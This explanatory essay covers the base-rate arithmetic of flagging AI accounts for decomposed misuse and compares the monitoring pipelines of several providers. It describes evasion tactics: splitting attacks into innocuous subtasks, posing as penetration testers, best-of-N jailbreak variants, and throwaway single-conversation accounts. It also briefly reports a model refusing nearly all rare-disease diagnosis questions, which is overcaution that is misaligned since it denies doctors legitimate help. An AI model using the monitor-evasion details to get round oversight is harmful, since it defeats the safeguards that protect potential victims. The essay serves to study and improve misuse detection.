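# False positives and base rates when flagging AI accounts from their request history

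## What is an account-level flag, and what is it meant to catch?

Companies that offer AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon, monitor how customers use them and can warn, restrict or ban people who break the rules. Much of this monitoring examines one request at a time. An account-level flag is a judgment, based on many of an account's requests, that somebody is probably misusing the account. Providers hope to catch, among other things, decomposed misuse, in which a person pursues a harmful goal through separate requests that each look acceptable alone. But students, novelists, researchers and security professionals send many of the same requests for ordinary reasons, so providers can flag someone who has done nothing wrong. How often this happens depends on how good the detector is and how rare the misuse is.

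A well-documented case is an espionage campaign that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, detected in mid-September 2025 and made public that November. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that used the company's programming tool, Claude Code, to try to break into roughly thirty organisations, and succeeded in a handful of cases. The group's software divided each attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning a system for weaknesses or checking whether a password worked, and passed these to separate instances of Claude. Each job looked legitimate in isolation. The operators also claimed to work for cybersecurity firms testing defences, and most of their tools were standard open-source ones that real testers use. The overall plan stayed in the group's own software, which tracked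 progress and combined results across sessions.

Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. The company then spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it found them. It did not publish how the detector works, but Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* later gave state-sponsored espionage as an example of misuse that classifiers can detect only by looking across many requests.

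The campaign's speed made it easier to detect. At its peak it produced thousands of requests, often several per second, a pace no human hacker could match. Someone who asks six careful questions over two months leaves no such trace and looks much more like a student. The campaign shows that decomposed misuse happens and that a provider can sometimes detect it by looking at requests together, but it is weak evidence about slower, less conspicuous misuse and about how common decomposed misuse is. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the same method has since spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, including lone individuals, but adds that its published cases are the most notable ones and not typical misuse.

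### Why one request is not enough

A check on a single request can use only the information in that request. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues) gives the example of a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website. The user might be testing the site's interface, or might be running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. Telling these apart requires knowing how many clicks there are, on what, and what the user did before and after. The text of the request doesn't contain that information, so a better classifier would not help.

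Requests of this kind are dual-use, meaning the answer serves both legitimate and harmful purposes. A provider that judges each request separately can refuse everybody or answer everybody, but neither policy singles out the person with the harmful project. Context from a user's other requests might. Anthropic also mentions a simpler pattern, "best-of-N" jailbreaking, in which a user sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will get past the model's safeguards. One odd variation is weak evidence of this, but three hundred in an afternoon are hard to explain innocently unless the user's job is to test safeguards.

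OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) similarly says that harmful intentions often become clear only when a system views several interactions together, and that bad actors may coordinate across accounts or disguise a threat as routine research.

So providers keep a history. Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has required 30-day retention of prompts and outputs for its most capable models. The rule covers business customers who previously had "zero data retention", meaning that the provider stored nothing after answering, and it also applies on other companies' cloud platforms. Many customers in regulated industries found this hard to accept. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* offers them a compromise in which the history can be stored in the customer's own cloud storage, automated systems search a rolling window of it, and any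 flags go to the customer's staff. Eligible customers keep zero retention on certain models until the new system is ready. OpenAI has been testing its own version, which looks for patterns across interactions without giving OpenAI staff access to the content.

An account's history may also consist of classifier scores without the text they were based on. In 2024, Anthropic's policy was to keep flagged consumer prompts for up to two years and the scores from its safety classifiers for seven. Under a policy like that, a later reviewer could have a score but not the prompt behind it, and so would have little to check.

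### The path from a request to a ban

A classifier, a model that sorts text by type and severity of harm, first scores each request and often the answer as well. The provider then combines each account's scores. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, says its account score depends on how often harmful content appears, how severe it is and whether the behaviour seems intentional, so repeated jailbreak attempts raise the score. If the score passes some threshold, the provider reviews the account or acts on it.

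OpenAI has published its process for restricting access to GPT-5 through its API, the interface developers use to connect their own software to a model. OpenAI classifies requests into risk thresholds. If an organisation repeatedly hits high thresholds, the API returns an error and OpenAI sends a warning email. If the requests continue past a stated period, usually seven days, the organisation loses access to the model. OpenAI says it may currently apply these restrictions to risky or suspicious biological or chemical activity.

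An account may belong to a business with thousands of users, such as a company that runs a study app for biology students. A few users who ask alarming questions could get the whole company's account flagged. OpenAI therefore recommends that developers attach a "safety identifier" to each request, a stable code for the individual end user, so that it can block one person without blocking the others. The milder measure against a user is to hold back an answer while OpenAI runs further checks. The severe one is to block the identifier from its models altogether. OpenAI requires high confidence for a block, and it cannot currently unblock an individual identifier.

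The warning period protects some innocent customers better than others. The study-app company can use its seven days to find the users responsible. A toxicology laboratory has no such remedy, because the requests that score as risky are its ordinary work and it will go on sending them. (OpenAI points such users to a special access programme for the life sciences.)

A second limitation matters more for decomposed misuse. OpenAI's process counts individual requests that already score high. A person who has divided a project well sends requests that each score low, so even a large number of them may never trigger a warning. Sumers and colleagues, who work on safeguards at Anthropic, similarly criticize the usual methods because a classifier reduces each interaction to a single number, which discards the information that would have connected one interaction to the next.

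Their alternative keeps more of the content. A language model first condenses each interaction into a summary of a few hundred tokens (a token is a word or part of one), recording what the user seemed to want and what happened. The model then reads hundreds of these summaries together, typically all from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern, with a harm rating and references to representative interactions. Human reviewers read the report first. If they agree that it suggests a violation, they read the cited prompts and a random sample of others before deciding. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) says that the company uses the method to find behaviour that might look like a violation "only in aggregate", such as automated influence operations. This comes much closer to detecting decomposed misuse than a tally of high scores does. But the model has to infer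 a purpose from innocuous acts, and this is the step at which an innocent user with unusual interests is most at risk of being wrongly flagged.

Practice differs between products even within one company. Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, which cover its specialised cyber models, an organisation whose suspicious activity exceeds certain thresholds can lose access temporarily while OpenAI reviews the activity. The restriction itself lasts seven days, rather than following a seven-day grace period, and a customer who wants access back sooner must contact support. Where the organisation supplies safety identifiers, OpenAI may restrict only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. OpenAI acknowledges that it is still calibrating its systems and that they may occasionally flag legitimate security research or defensive work. In June 2026 it described a gentler response for GPT-5.6,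 in which a high volume of risky-looking cyber or biology requests could lead to extra checks on everything the account sent, whatever the subject, until the activity died down.

Amazon Bedrock is a cloud service from Amazon Web Services (AWS) that offers models from several developers. *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, as it stood in early June 2026, describes detection as fully automated, with no person reading the inputs or outputs. Classifiers assign a type of harm and a level of confidence, and the system searches their results for recurring behaviour. When it finds a potential violation, AWS may email the account holder to ask about the use. It may suspend customers who do not reply, or who are unwilling or unable to comply with the rules. AWS therefore relies on the customer's explanation for some of what a human reviewer would assess at other services. This protects privacy, but a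 customer who misses the email may be suspended.

Microsoft's approach falls in between. It uses automated review first, and authorised employees may review cases where the automated system does not reach the required level of confidence. Customers with sensitive data can apply to opt out of human review, but Microsoft warns that detection may then be less accurate. None of these descriptions includes an error rate, so we cannot tell from them which approach wrongs fewer people.

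When someone uses a chatbot directly, OpenAI may warn them, suspend their account temporarily or close it permanently, and they can appeal each of these decisions. The company says that discussing a sensitive topic does not by itself lead to permanent closure.

### Bans that have nothing to do with hidden projects

Most of what providers publish about bans groups them all together, whatever the reason. Anthropic (2026) reports that it banned 11.4 million accounts from January to June 2026 for breaching its usage policy, its terms of service or its rules on supported regions. That total includes both people who signed up from a country where Claude is not available and people who tried to build a weapon.

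Providers act against accounts for many reasons. OpenAI's include spam, phishing and the improper sharing of accounts or API keys, and the company also restricts accounts over suspected break-ins or an unfinished age check. Providers also have commercial reasons to stop the use of stolen payment cards and the resale of access. A provider can often establish where an account comes from, or that a card payment was fraudulent, without reading any prompts, but a flag for decomposed misuse depends on an inference about what a person intends to do with a set of answers. There is no reason to expect the two kinds of decision to be wrong equally often, so we can learn almost nothing about the error rate of decomposed-misuse flags from an error rate for all bans.

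A narrower figure comes from Anthropic's analysis of 832 accounts that it banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for violating the cyber-related parts of its policy. The 832 may not include every such ban, and the period only partly overlaps with that of the larger total, so dividing one by the other would be a mistake. Nor is the figure a count of decomposed misuse, because the policy forbids requests for malware whether they are made openly or carefully split into parts.

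### How to measure the errors

Suppose a provider has 1,000 accounts, 20 of them engage in decomposed misuse, and its detector flags 65 accounts. These numbers are invented and chosen for easy arithmetic.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Misusing the service | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Innocent | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

The 16 accounts that the detector flagged correctly are true positives, and the 49 innocent accounts that it flagged are false positives. "Innocent" here means innocent of the misuse the flag is meant to catch. A spammer whom the detector mistakes for a bomb-maker is still a false positive, although the provider may have other grounds for a ban.

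Four rates follow from the table:

- The base rate is the share of all accounts that are in fact engaged in the misuse, before anyone considers a flag: 20 out of 1,000, or 2%.
- Recall is the share of misusing accounts that the detector flags: 16 out of 20, or 80%.
- The false positive rate is the share of innocent accounts that it flags: 49 out of 980, or 5%.
- Precision is the share of flagged accounts that really are misusing the service: 16 out of 65, or about 25%.

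People easily confuse the false positive rate with precision, but a low false positive rate doesn't guarantee high precision. This detector flags only 5% of innocent accounts, yet three out of four accounts it flags are innocent. Both are true because the false positive rate is a share of all innocent accounts, while precision is a share of all flagged accounts. An innocent user who wants to know the chance of being flagged needs the false positive rate, while a staff member deciding whether to ban a flagged account needs the precision. Precision depends on the base rate as well as on the detector, so the same detector is less precise when misuse is rarer.

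Companies and researchers report false positive rates per request, per conversation or per account. These rates are not interchangeable, because one account may send thousands of requests and each one could be wrongly flagged.

The table depends on a reliable record of which accounts are innocent, and no provider has one. Sumers and colleagues calculated precision and recall by comparing their system's ratings with the judgments of human reviewers. This is a sensible method, but the reviewers had to judge intent from prompts alone. The four missed accounts are even harder to count, because nobody has a reason to open them. Unless the provider also reviews a sample of accounts it did not flag, they look just like the other 931.

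## How rare is decomposed misuse among people who ask similar questions?

No outsider can measure how common decomposed misuse is, and the AI companies may not know either. A rough estimate requires the number of accounts that pursue a harmful project through acceptable-looking requests and the number that send similar requests for ordinary reasons. The best evidence for the first number is OpenAI's and Anthropic's threat reports, which describe misuse they have detected and stopped. Evidence for the second comes from workforce and enrolment statistics and a few large studies of how people use chatbots.

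### What the threat reports add up to

OpenAI disrupted and reported over 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025, according to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). A network is a group of accounts that seem to belong to one operation. Later reports add about a dozen operations: seven in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), two in its *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) and one in a report it published in August 2026. Two more followed in October 2026, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* (2026). The total is a little over 50 in less than three years.

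ChatGPT had 800 million users in October 2025, according to Herald Business' *OpenAI reaches 1 billion users* (2026). By December 2026 it had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026) from the Chinese technology site IT之家. If every network were a single account, 50 networks would be one user in 24 million.

That figure is far too low to use as a base rate, partly because it counts networks rather than accounts. OpenAI usually gives the size of an operation only as "a cluster" or "a small set" of accounts. One of its February 2026 cases involved a single account, which it linked to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement. Anthropic has found networks of several thousand fraudulent accounts, but these served companies that were harvesting Claude's answers to train rival models, which is a different offence from the ones discussed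 here.

Converting between counts of accounts and counts of people can be hard. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Bans ChatGPT Accounts Used by Russian, Iranian, and Chinese Hacker Groups* (2025) describes a Russian-speaking malware developer who signed up with temporary email addresses, used each account for one conversation to make one small improvement to the malware, and then abandoned it. Counting people gives one case of misuse, while counting accounts gives several. Because each account held only one conversation, none had a history worth reviewing.

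There are also other reasons an account may not correspond to one person. Anthropic linked nine accounts to a freelance team in Russia that was building software for a swarm of armed drones, but eight of the nine did only ordinary freelance work. Another account was a reseller's relay that served more than a dozen unrelated customers, so its history mixed their work. After Anthropic banned the operator of a platform that gave virologists covert access to Claude, the operator returned within days and later registered subscriptions under new identities. Because banned people can open new accounts, bans increase the number of malicious accounts without increasing the number of malicious people.

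The published cases also include only operations that a company detected and chose to describe. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) presents four cases, picked because they illustrated trends, and mentions that there were others. Security Management's *Cyber Crime at Scale* counts ten in Anthropic's next report, published that August.

The largest published count of individual accounts is still Anthropic's set of 832 cyber-related bans. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) includes only accounts with enough detail to classify the techniques involved, so the count excludes some accounts that Anthropic caught and all those it missed.

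The published counts are therefore a minimum for serious misuse in general. It is less clear whether they are a minimum for decomposed misuse, because many of the documented operations were not decomposed at all. For example, some workers at a Cambodian romance scam told ChatGPT that their occupation was "scammer" when they asked for tax advice. The figure of 832 bans, 560 of them on accounts that used Claude to develop malware, also doesn't separate open requests from divided ones.

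OpenAI and Anthropic described split-up work, or requests that looked ordinary one at a time, in only eleven of the cases. These are the single-conversation malware developer, three hacking operations in OpenAI's October 2025 report, the espionage campaign that Anthropic uncovered in 2025, and six cases in Anthropic's 2026 report. Those six are four weapons programmes whose developers spread their work over many sessions to conceal its purpose, a Russian procurement manager who sent a series of mundane requests for quotes and tender documents, and a network of fake dating apps whose deception was not visible inside any single exchange. Other readers might count a few more or fewer, but the total would still be tiny compared with a billion users.

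### The grey zone

In its October 2025 report, OpenAI says that "a meaningful share of threat activity" falls into a "gray zone" of requests that could be innocent or abusive depending on context. Its examples are translating text, modifying code and creating a website. OpenAI does not say how large the share is.

The three hacking cases in that report show what such requests look like. ChatGPT refused when one group of Russian-speaking criminals asked directly for malicious software, so the group asked for components instead, such as code to read stored browser data or to upload files through a messaging bot. OpenAI says these outputs are not malicious in themselves. A second group, working in Korean, asked for help with browser extensions and private network connections, and seems to have used each account for one narrow subject. A third asked how to install and run common open-source scanning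 tools, which security staff use every day.

OpenAI also had evidence from outside the conversations. It saw the Russian-speaking group post about its activities in a criminal Telegram channel. In the third case, someone had registered a ChatGPT account with an email address that had reportedly sent phishing messages. An innocent programmer with a very similar request history would have had no such evidence against them. We can't tell how confident OpenAI would have been with only the requests to go on, but the published cases probably overrepresent offenders who left evidence elsewhere.

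### No provider has published a prevalence estimate

No AI provider appears to have published an estimate of the share of its accounts that engage in decomposed misuse. Companies can produce such figures for other rare behaviour. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning, and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. It warned that when conversations are this rare, small differences in measurement can change the result substantially. Decomposed misuse would be even harder to measure because the people doing it try to hide their purpose, while people in distress often say that they are.

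OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as to run them. Scamming would then make up at least a quarter of those two uses combined, which is a very high proportion. But the estimate counts uses, not accounts, and scammers are heavy users. It also covers an easier distinction than the one here, because a person who pastes in a suspicious message and asks whether it is genuine doesn't look much like a person drafting hundreds of scam messages.

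Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with "adversarial state institutions", its term for bodies tied to hostile governments, and found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, even though the population was chosen because it was suspicious, but some had notable dual-use potential. This search came closer to an audit than case studies do, but Anthropic did not say how many of the 35 efforts it considered harmful, so the findings don't give a rate of misuse.

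A random audit would need an enormous sample to measure the rate of decomposed misuse. If reviewers examined 10,000 randomly chosen accounts and found none, they could conclude with 95% confidence only that the true rate was below about 3 in 10,000. If the true rate were 1 in 100,000, they would have to read about 300,000 complete histories to expect to find three cases. They would also have to recognise those cases, and a larger sample wouldn't help with that. Anthropic says that it isn't possible to identify a user's intent reliably in highly technical dual-use fields.

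### Who else asks these questions

Security professionals have the request histories that most resemble those of criminals. A penetration tester, whom an organisation hires to attack its own systems, may spend weeks asking how to scan a network, get past antivirus software, collect passwords and move from one machine to the next. An intruder needs the same steps in much the same order. Testers also work for one client after another, so an account may show a string of unrelated targets. Unlike the intruder, the tester has permission, but it is in a contract that the AI provider has never seen.

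ISC2, a professional association for cybersecurity, estimated in 2024 that 5.5 million people worldwide work in the field. Most of them configure firewalls, write policies or respond to alerts rather than attack systems, and I know of no reliable global count of penetration testers. The estimate also omits hobbyists and many programmers who ask similar questions. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) used software to classify about a million conversations and found that computer programming made up 4.2% of messages. At the 18 billion messages a week it reports for mid-2025, that is roughly 750 million programming messages a week, excluding those from business accounts and specialised programming tools.

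Life-science researchers are a smaller group, but their request histories can look more alarming. A virologist might ask over several months which genes help a virus evade the immune system, how to delete them, how to test the altered virus in mice and how to write up the plan for a funder. One of Anthropic's cases was a grant application for work on orthopoxviruses, which include smallpox. The aim was to find a gene whose removal weakens the virus. Anthropic points out that this knowledge is equally useful to someone who wants to preserve or strengthen the gene's effect. In another case, a researcher was designing new molecules from animal venoms. The stated aim was to develop painkillers, but the collection also covered targets linked to paralysis.

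Anthropic published five such biology cases and did not assert harmful intent in any of them. It banned the accounts it had investigated, two of them explicitly for evading its rules on supported regions. The users had often hidden their locations, and one asked Claude to keep the names of a toxin and some viral proteins vague in progress reports. This could indicate a weapons programme, or only a laboratory that is careful about unpublished or sensitive work. Counting these five cases as misuse would greatly change any base rate for biology, because so few others have been published.

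The base rate also depends on how many innocent researchers ask similar questions. UNESCO counted about 8.9 million full-time-equivalent researchers in all fields in 2018. There is no good global figure for those in the life sciences, or for the few who work with dangerous pathogens or toxins. If a tenth of all researchers were life scientists, there would be nearly 900,000, but that fraction is only a guess.

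There are far more **students**. UNESCO put worldwide enrolment in higher education at 264 million in 2023. If 5% of them studied chemistry, microbiology or computer security, that would be 13 million people, more than twice ISC2's estimate for the whole security workforce. Chatterji and colleagues found that about a tenth of ChatGPT messages asked for tutoring or teaching. In Anthropic's 2025 study of about 575,000 Claude conversations by university students, more than a third were about computer science, which accounts for only about 5% of US degrees.

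A student's history is hard to classify because the questions progress from definitions to mechanisms to a practical exercise, while the student visibly becomes more capable. One person Anthropic banned in 2025 followed much the same path, starting as a novice with simple scripts and ending with a program for generating malware that security software would not detect. The final program made the purpose clear, but a reviewer who saw only the first half of the history would have had difficulty distinguishing it from a good term's work. Students also change subject when the syllabus does, and their questions tend to overlap with misuse in bursts before a deadline.

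Novelists ask about things they have no professional reason to know. Over a year, someone writing a crime novel may repeatedly ask about the same poison, including how it tastes, how quickly it acts, whether a pathologist would find it and how a character could get it without attracting attention. A reader of crime fiction might wonder about any one of these, but together they cover the planning of a murder, and reviewers would normally see the questions about avoiding detection as a bad sign. The writer may well explain that the questions are for a book, but a poisoner might give the same explanation.

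There is no count of novelists, since anyone can start a novel and most people who do are unpaid. The nearest substitute is the number of messages that involve writing fiction. Chatterji and colleagues put this at 1.4% of ChatGPT messages, or about 250 million a week at mid-2025 volumes. Most of these would not trigger a safety classifier. But stories about poisonings, bombs and break-ins are common, and even a small fraction of 250 million would greatly outnumber all the messages in the published poison or explosives cases. Novelists are a smaller source of false positives for cyber misuse, because the incriminating requests usually involve working code, which a thriller rarely needs.

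### A plausible range of base rates

The table gives a low and a high estimate for ChatGPT, both based on the count of OpenAI's published networks. The numbers of networks and users come from published figures. The other inputs are assumptions, chosen to be defensible for a low or a high estimate.

| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Published networks | 50 | 50 |
| Accounts per network | 10 | 100 |
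| Share that are decomposed misuse | 20% | 50% |
| Share of all such accounts that OpenAI caught and published | 10% | 2% |
| Implied number of accounts | 1,000 | 125,000 |
| As a share of 1.2 billion users | 1 in 1.2 million | about 1 in 10,000 |
| As a share of 12 million dual-use users | 1 in 12,000 | about 1 in 100 |

The two estimates differ by a factor of 125, mostly because of inputs that outsiders can't check. The comparison is also rough because it sets cases accumulated over almost three years against one week's users. Someone who believed that OpenAI catches only one case in a thousand could reach a much higher figure without contradicting the threat reports.

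The last row matters most for judging a flag because it gives the base rate among people whose histories resemble misuse. A detector is unlikely to flag someone who asks for recipes and cover letters, so nearly all its false positives will come from this group. The table assumes that 1% of users, or 12 million people, have dual-use histories, and that everyone engaged in decomposed misuse is among them. If the group were a tenth of that size, the base rates in it would be ten times as high.

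Starting from the dual-use rate also keeps a reviewer from counting the same evidence twice. If the reviewer starts from the rate of misuse among all users, an account's questions about toxins are evidence, since most people never ask about them. But the rate among people who ask about toxins already accounts for those questions, so a reviewer who starts there needs further evidence, such as an attempt to conceal a purchase.

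The 832 banned accounts offer a separate check on the high estimate. If 5% of the 5.5 million people in cybersecurity attack systems professionally and a quarter of those use Claude, that group would number about 69,000, and the banned accounts would make up roughly 1.2% of the two groups combined. Adding students and hobbyists or removing the banned attackers who didn't try to hide their purpose would lower the percentage. Adding the attackers whom Anthropic missed or left out of the analysis would raise it.

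A reasonable estimate is therefore that about 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 accounts with dual-use histories involve decomposed misuse. The rate for biology is probably near the bottom of that range or below it, because the published cases include no confirmed intent to cause harm. The rate for cyber misuse is probably nearer the top. The rate for scams may well be above the range, judging by OpenAI's three-to-one estimate, although much of that activity is not decomposed.

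The range also depends on how well people hide their purpose. Someone who splits a malware project into recognisable hacking tasks has to be distinguished from security professionals. The Russian procurement manager asked for price quotes, supplier lists and help with tender documents, which purchasing clerks all over the world also ask for. When the separate requests are more ordinary, more innocent people send similar ones, so the base rate of misuse among all the senders is lower.

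## How often is a flag right when misuse is rare?

When misuse is very rare, a detector can clear 99.9% of innocent accounts and still be wrong about almost every account it flags, because the other 0.1% of innocent accounts can far outnumber all the malicious ones.

Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts and 100 of them engage in decomposed misuse. That is a base rate of 1 in 100,000, which falls between the low and high estimates for all ChatGPT users. Suppose also that the provider's detector has 90% recall and a false positive rate of 0.1% per account. It will flag 90 of the 100 malicious accounts and about 10,000 of the 9,999,900 innocent ones. Only 90 of the roughly 10,090 flagged accounts are malicious, so the precision is about 0.9%. If the provider banned them all, it would ban about 111 innocent customers for every offender.

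Anyone who concludes that an account flagged by this detector is 99.9% likely to be malicious commits the base-rate fallacy, the mistake of ignoring how rare misuse is.

### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the same answer for any set of numbers. If *b* is the base rate, *r* the recall and *f* the false positive rate, then

precision = (*b* × *r*) / (*b* × *r* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

The top line is the share of all accounts that the detector flags correctly. The bottom line adds the share that it flags wrongly.

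The rule is easier to use with odds, which here means the ratio of malicious accounts to innocent ones:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds that an account is malicious, before considering the flag, are 100 to 9,999,900, or 1 to 99,999. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a flag is for a malicious account than for an innocent one. It equals the recall divided by the false positive rate, or 0.9 / 0.001 = 900. Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives posterior odds of 900 to 99,999, or about 1 to 111, which is again a precision of 0.9%.

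A likelihood ratio of 900 is strong evidence. It raises the probability of misuse from 0.001% to 0.9%. The account is still probably innocent, but a reviewer would have good reason to look at it more closely.

For a flag to be right half the time, the likelihood ratio must cancel out the prior odds, so it must be about 100,000. With recall still at 90%, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 111,000, so the detector could wrongly flag only 90 of nearly 10 million innocent accounts. For a precision of 90%, it could wrongly flag only ten, or about one per million.

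*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that a new version of Anthropic's classifiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons flagged 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.38% for an earlier system. If every one of those flags was wrong, the false positive rate would be 1 in 2,000, which is low but still about 55 times the rate required here. It is also a rate per exchange (a prompt and its answer), not per account.

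Courts face a similar problem with tools that predict whether a defendant will commit a violent crime if released before trial. Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, calculates that at a base rate of 1%, a "high risk" label needs a likelihood ratio of 99 to be right half the time. Existing tools seem to achieve ratios between 2 and 6.

Pollanen also proves that recalibration, which adjusts a detector's scores to match observed frequencies, can't close the gap. For example, a provider might discover that only 3% of accounts scored "92% risk" are malicious, and relabel the score "3% risk". The new label is more accurate and might stop a reviewer from acting rashly. But the accounts stay in the same order, so the detector is no better at separating malicious accounts from innocent ones.

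### Why raising recall barely helps

The table shows the precision of three detectors at different base rates. The first is the one from the example, the second catches every malicious account, and the third wrongly flags a tenth as many accounts as the first.

| Base rate | Recall 90%, false positive rate 0.1% | Recall 100%, false positive rate 0.1% | Recall 90%, false positive rate 0.01% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
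| 1 in 1,000 | 47% | 50% | 90% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8.3% | 9.1% | 47% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.89% | 0.99% | 8.3% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.09% | 0.10% | 0.89% |

In the example, raising recall from 90% to 100% would catch ten more offenders, but 10,000 innocent accounts would still be flagged. Recall can't go any higher, and this change increases the likelihood ratio by only a ninth. The false positive rate can fall much further. Cutting it to a tenth makes the likelihood ratio ten times as large, just enough to offset misuse being ten times rarer, so the same percentages reappear one row lower in the last column.

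A detector that misses far more attacks than another can still have better precision. *Measuring Intrusion Detection Capability* (Gu, Fogla and colleagues, 2006) compares two hypothetical systems for detecting computer break-ins at a base rate of 1 in 100,000. The first misses only 1% of attacks and has a false positive rate of 0.2%. The second misses 30% but has a false positive rate of 0.1%, which gives it the higher precision, 0.7% against 0.49%. The first still scores higher on an overall measure that Gu and colleagues designed to account for both kinds of error. A provider worried about biological weapons might reasonably prefer the first system too, since every missed account could matter a great deal, but a smaller share of its flags would be correct.

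Researchers often test detectors on data in which attacks are common, which makes this problem easy to overlook. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) examined eleven evaluations of systems meant to detect when an outsider has taken control of an AI agent. In the test sets that also included normal samples, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the total. They then tested a detector of their own, which ranked a hijacked session as more suspicious than a normal one about 88% of the time, a good score on a standard measure. But at an attack rate of 2%, it raised about 12 false alerts for every true one, a precision of 7.6%, which implies a likelihood ratio of only about 4.

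*PhreshPhish* (2025) reports the same effect for detectors of fraudulent websites. Every model performed worse as the base rate fell towards 0.05%.

### An average can hide who gets flagged

People who do dual-use work are much more likely to be wrongly flagged than other innocent users, but the calculation so far assumes that the risk is the same for every innocent account.

Suppose 1% of the 10 million accounts do dual-use work, and all 100 malicious accounts are among them. The detector wrongly flags 5% of the innocent accounts in this group and 0.05% of the accounts outside it.

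| | Dual-use accounts | All other accounts | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Accounts | 100,000 | 9,900,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Malicious accounts | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| False positive rate | 5% | 0.05% | about 0.1% |
| Innocent accounts flagged | 4,995 | 4,950 | 9,945 |
| Malicious accounts flagged | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Precision | 1.8% | 0% | 0.9% |

The overall false positive rate is still about 0.1%, and a provider could truthfully publish that figure. But half of the wrongful flags fall on 1% of accounts. An innocent virologist has a 1 in 20 chance of being flagged, while a reader of the published average would assume 1 in 1,000.

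The average hides this because it weights each group by its size. Dual-use accounts are only 1% of the accounts averaged, so their 5% false positive rate adds just 0.05 percentage points to the overall rate. If the detector wrongly flagged 10% of them instead, the overall rate would rise only to 0.15%.

Looking only at the dual-use group roughly doubles precision, from about 0.9% to 1.8%, even though the base rate there is 1 in 1,000, a hundred times higher than among all accounts. The gain is small because the likelihood ratio falls from 900 to 18, since questions about pathogens or malware no longer set a malicious account apart. To reach 50% precision in this group, the detector would need to cut its false positive rate from 5% to about 0.09%.

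The 5% and 0.05% are invented, but real false positive rates can differ a lot between groups. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that Anthropic's safety classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in a general-knowledge test and 26% of those in a much harder, specialist one. Larger classifiers generally did better, so the gap may narrow.

*Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) describes a more extreme case. Anthropic had reported that its safeguards affected fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but Claude Fable 5 refused 17% of the questions in a test based on medical licensing exams and 99.4% in a test that asks for possible diagnoses of rare diseases. Okonkwo and colleagues couldn't establish whether the safeguards caused these refusals, and a refusal is much less serious than a ban. But a doctor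 who works on inherited metabolic disorders would have learned very little from the average about how often the model would refuse their questions.

False positives can have a trivial cause. *Escalate or Close* (2026) describes small AI models that check web traffic and pass suspicious requests on for closer inspection. One model escalated none of the harmless requests to 11 of 21 services, but 88% of those to another service, because the software using it kept sending a stray pair of curly brackets.

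Pollanen shows that flags can be less reliable for one group than another even when both contain the same share of offenders. In a worked example, a tool counts ten possible warning signs, and 3% of each group will offend. Each sign appears in 15% of the innocent people in the first group and 35% of those in the second, because the police watch the second group more closely. The same cut-off catches 62% of the offenders in both groups, but 64% of the people it flags in the first group will offend, compared with 11% in the second. Security professionals are in a similar position to the second group, except that their warning signs come from their jobs rather than from closer policing.

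### Axelsson's argument about intrusion detection

Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) brought this reasoning into computer security. Intrusion detection systems search a computer network's records for signs of a break-in. Axelsson argued that the limiting factor is how well they avoid false alarms, rather than how well they recognise attacks.

Axelsson imagined a small office with a couple of dozen users, whose computers produce a million log records a day. Two intrusions occur each day and each affects about ten records, so 20 records in a million, or 1 in 50,000, belong to an attack. If the system catches every attack and has a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, two thirds of its alarms are correct. If it catches only 70% of attacks, 58% of its alarms are still correct. But at a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms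 are correct, even if it catches every attack.

The office has one security officer, who probably has other duties. Axelsson expected that someone in this position would soon learn to ignore the alarms, including the real ones. There were no experiments on this in computer security, so Axelsson relied on research from places such as power stations and paper mills. That research suggested that most operators stop trusting a device well before half its alarms are false.

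Axelsson then compared the requirement with published test results. Several systems had false positive rates ten to a thousand times too high. A few, mostly systems that looked for known attacks rather than unusual behaviour, came close to the requirement, but Axelsson doubted that these results would carry over to real networks.

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* later applied the argument to users instead of log records, which is closer to flagging accounts. Because so few users are hackers, a user who triggers an alarm may still be more likely innocent than not, even if the system is good.

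### Were Axelsson's base rates too low?

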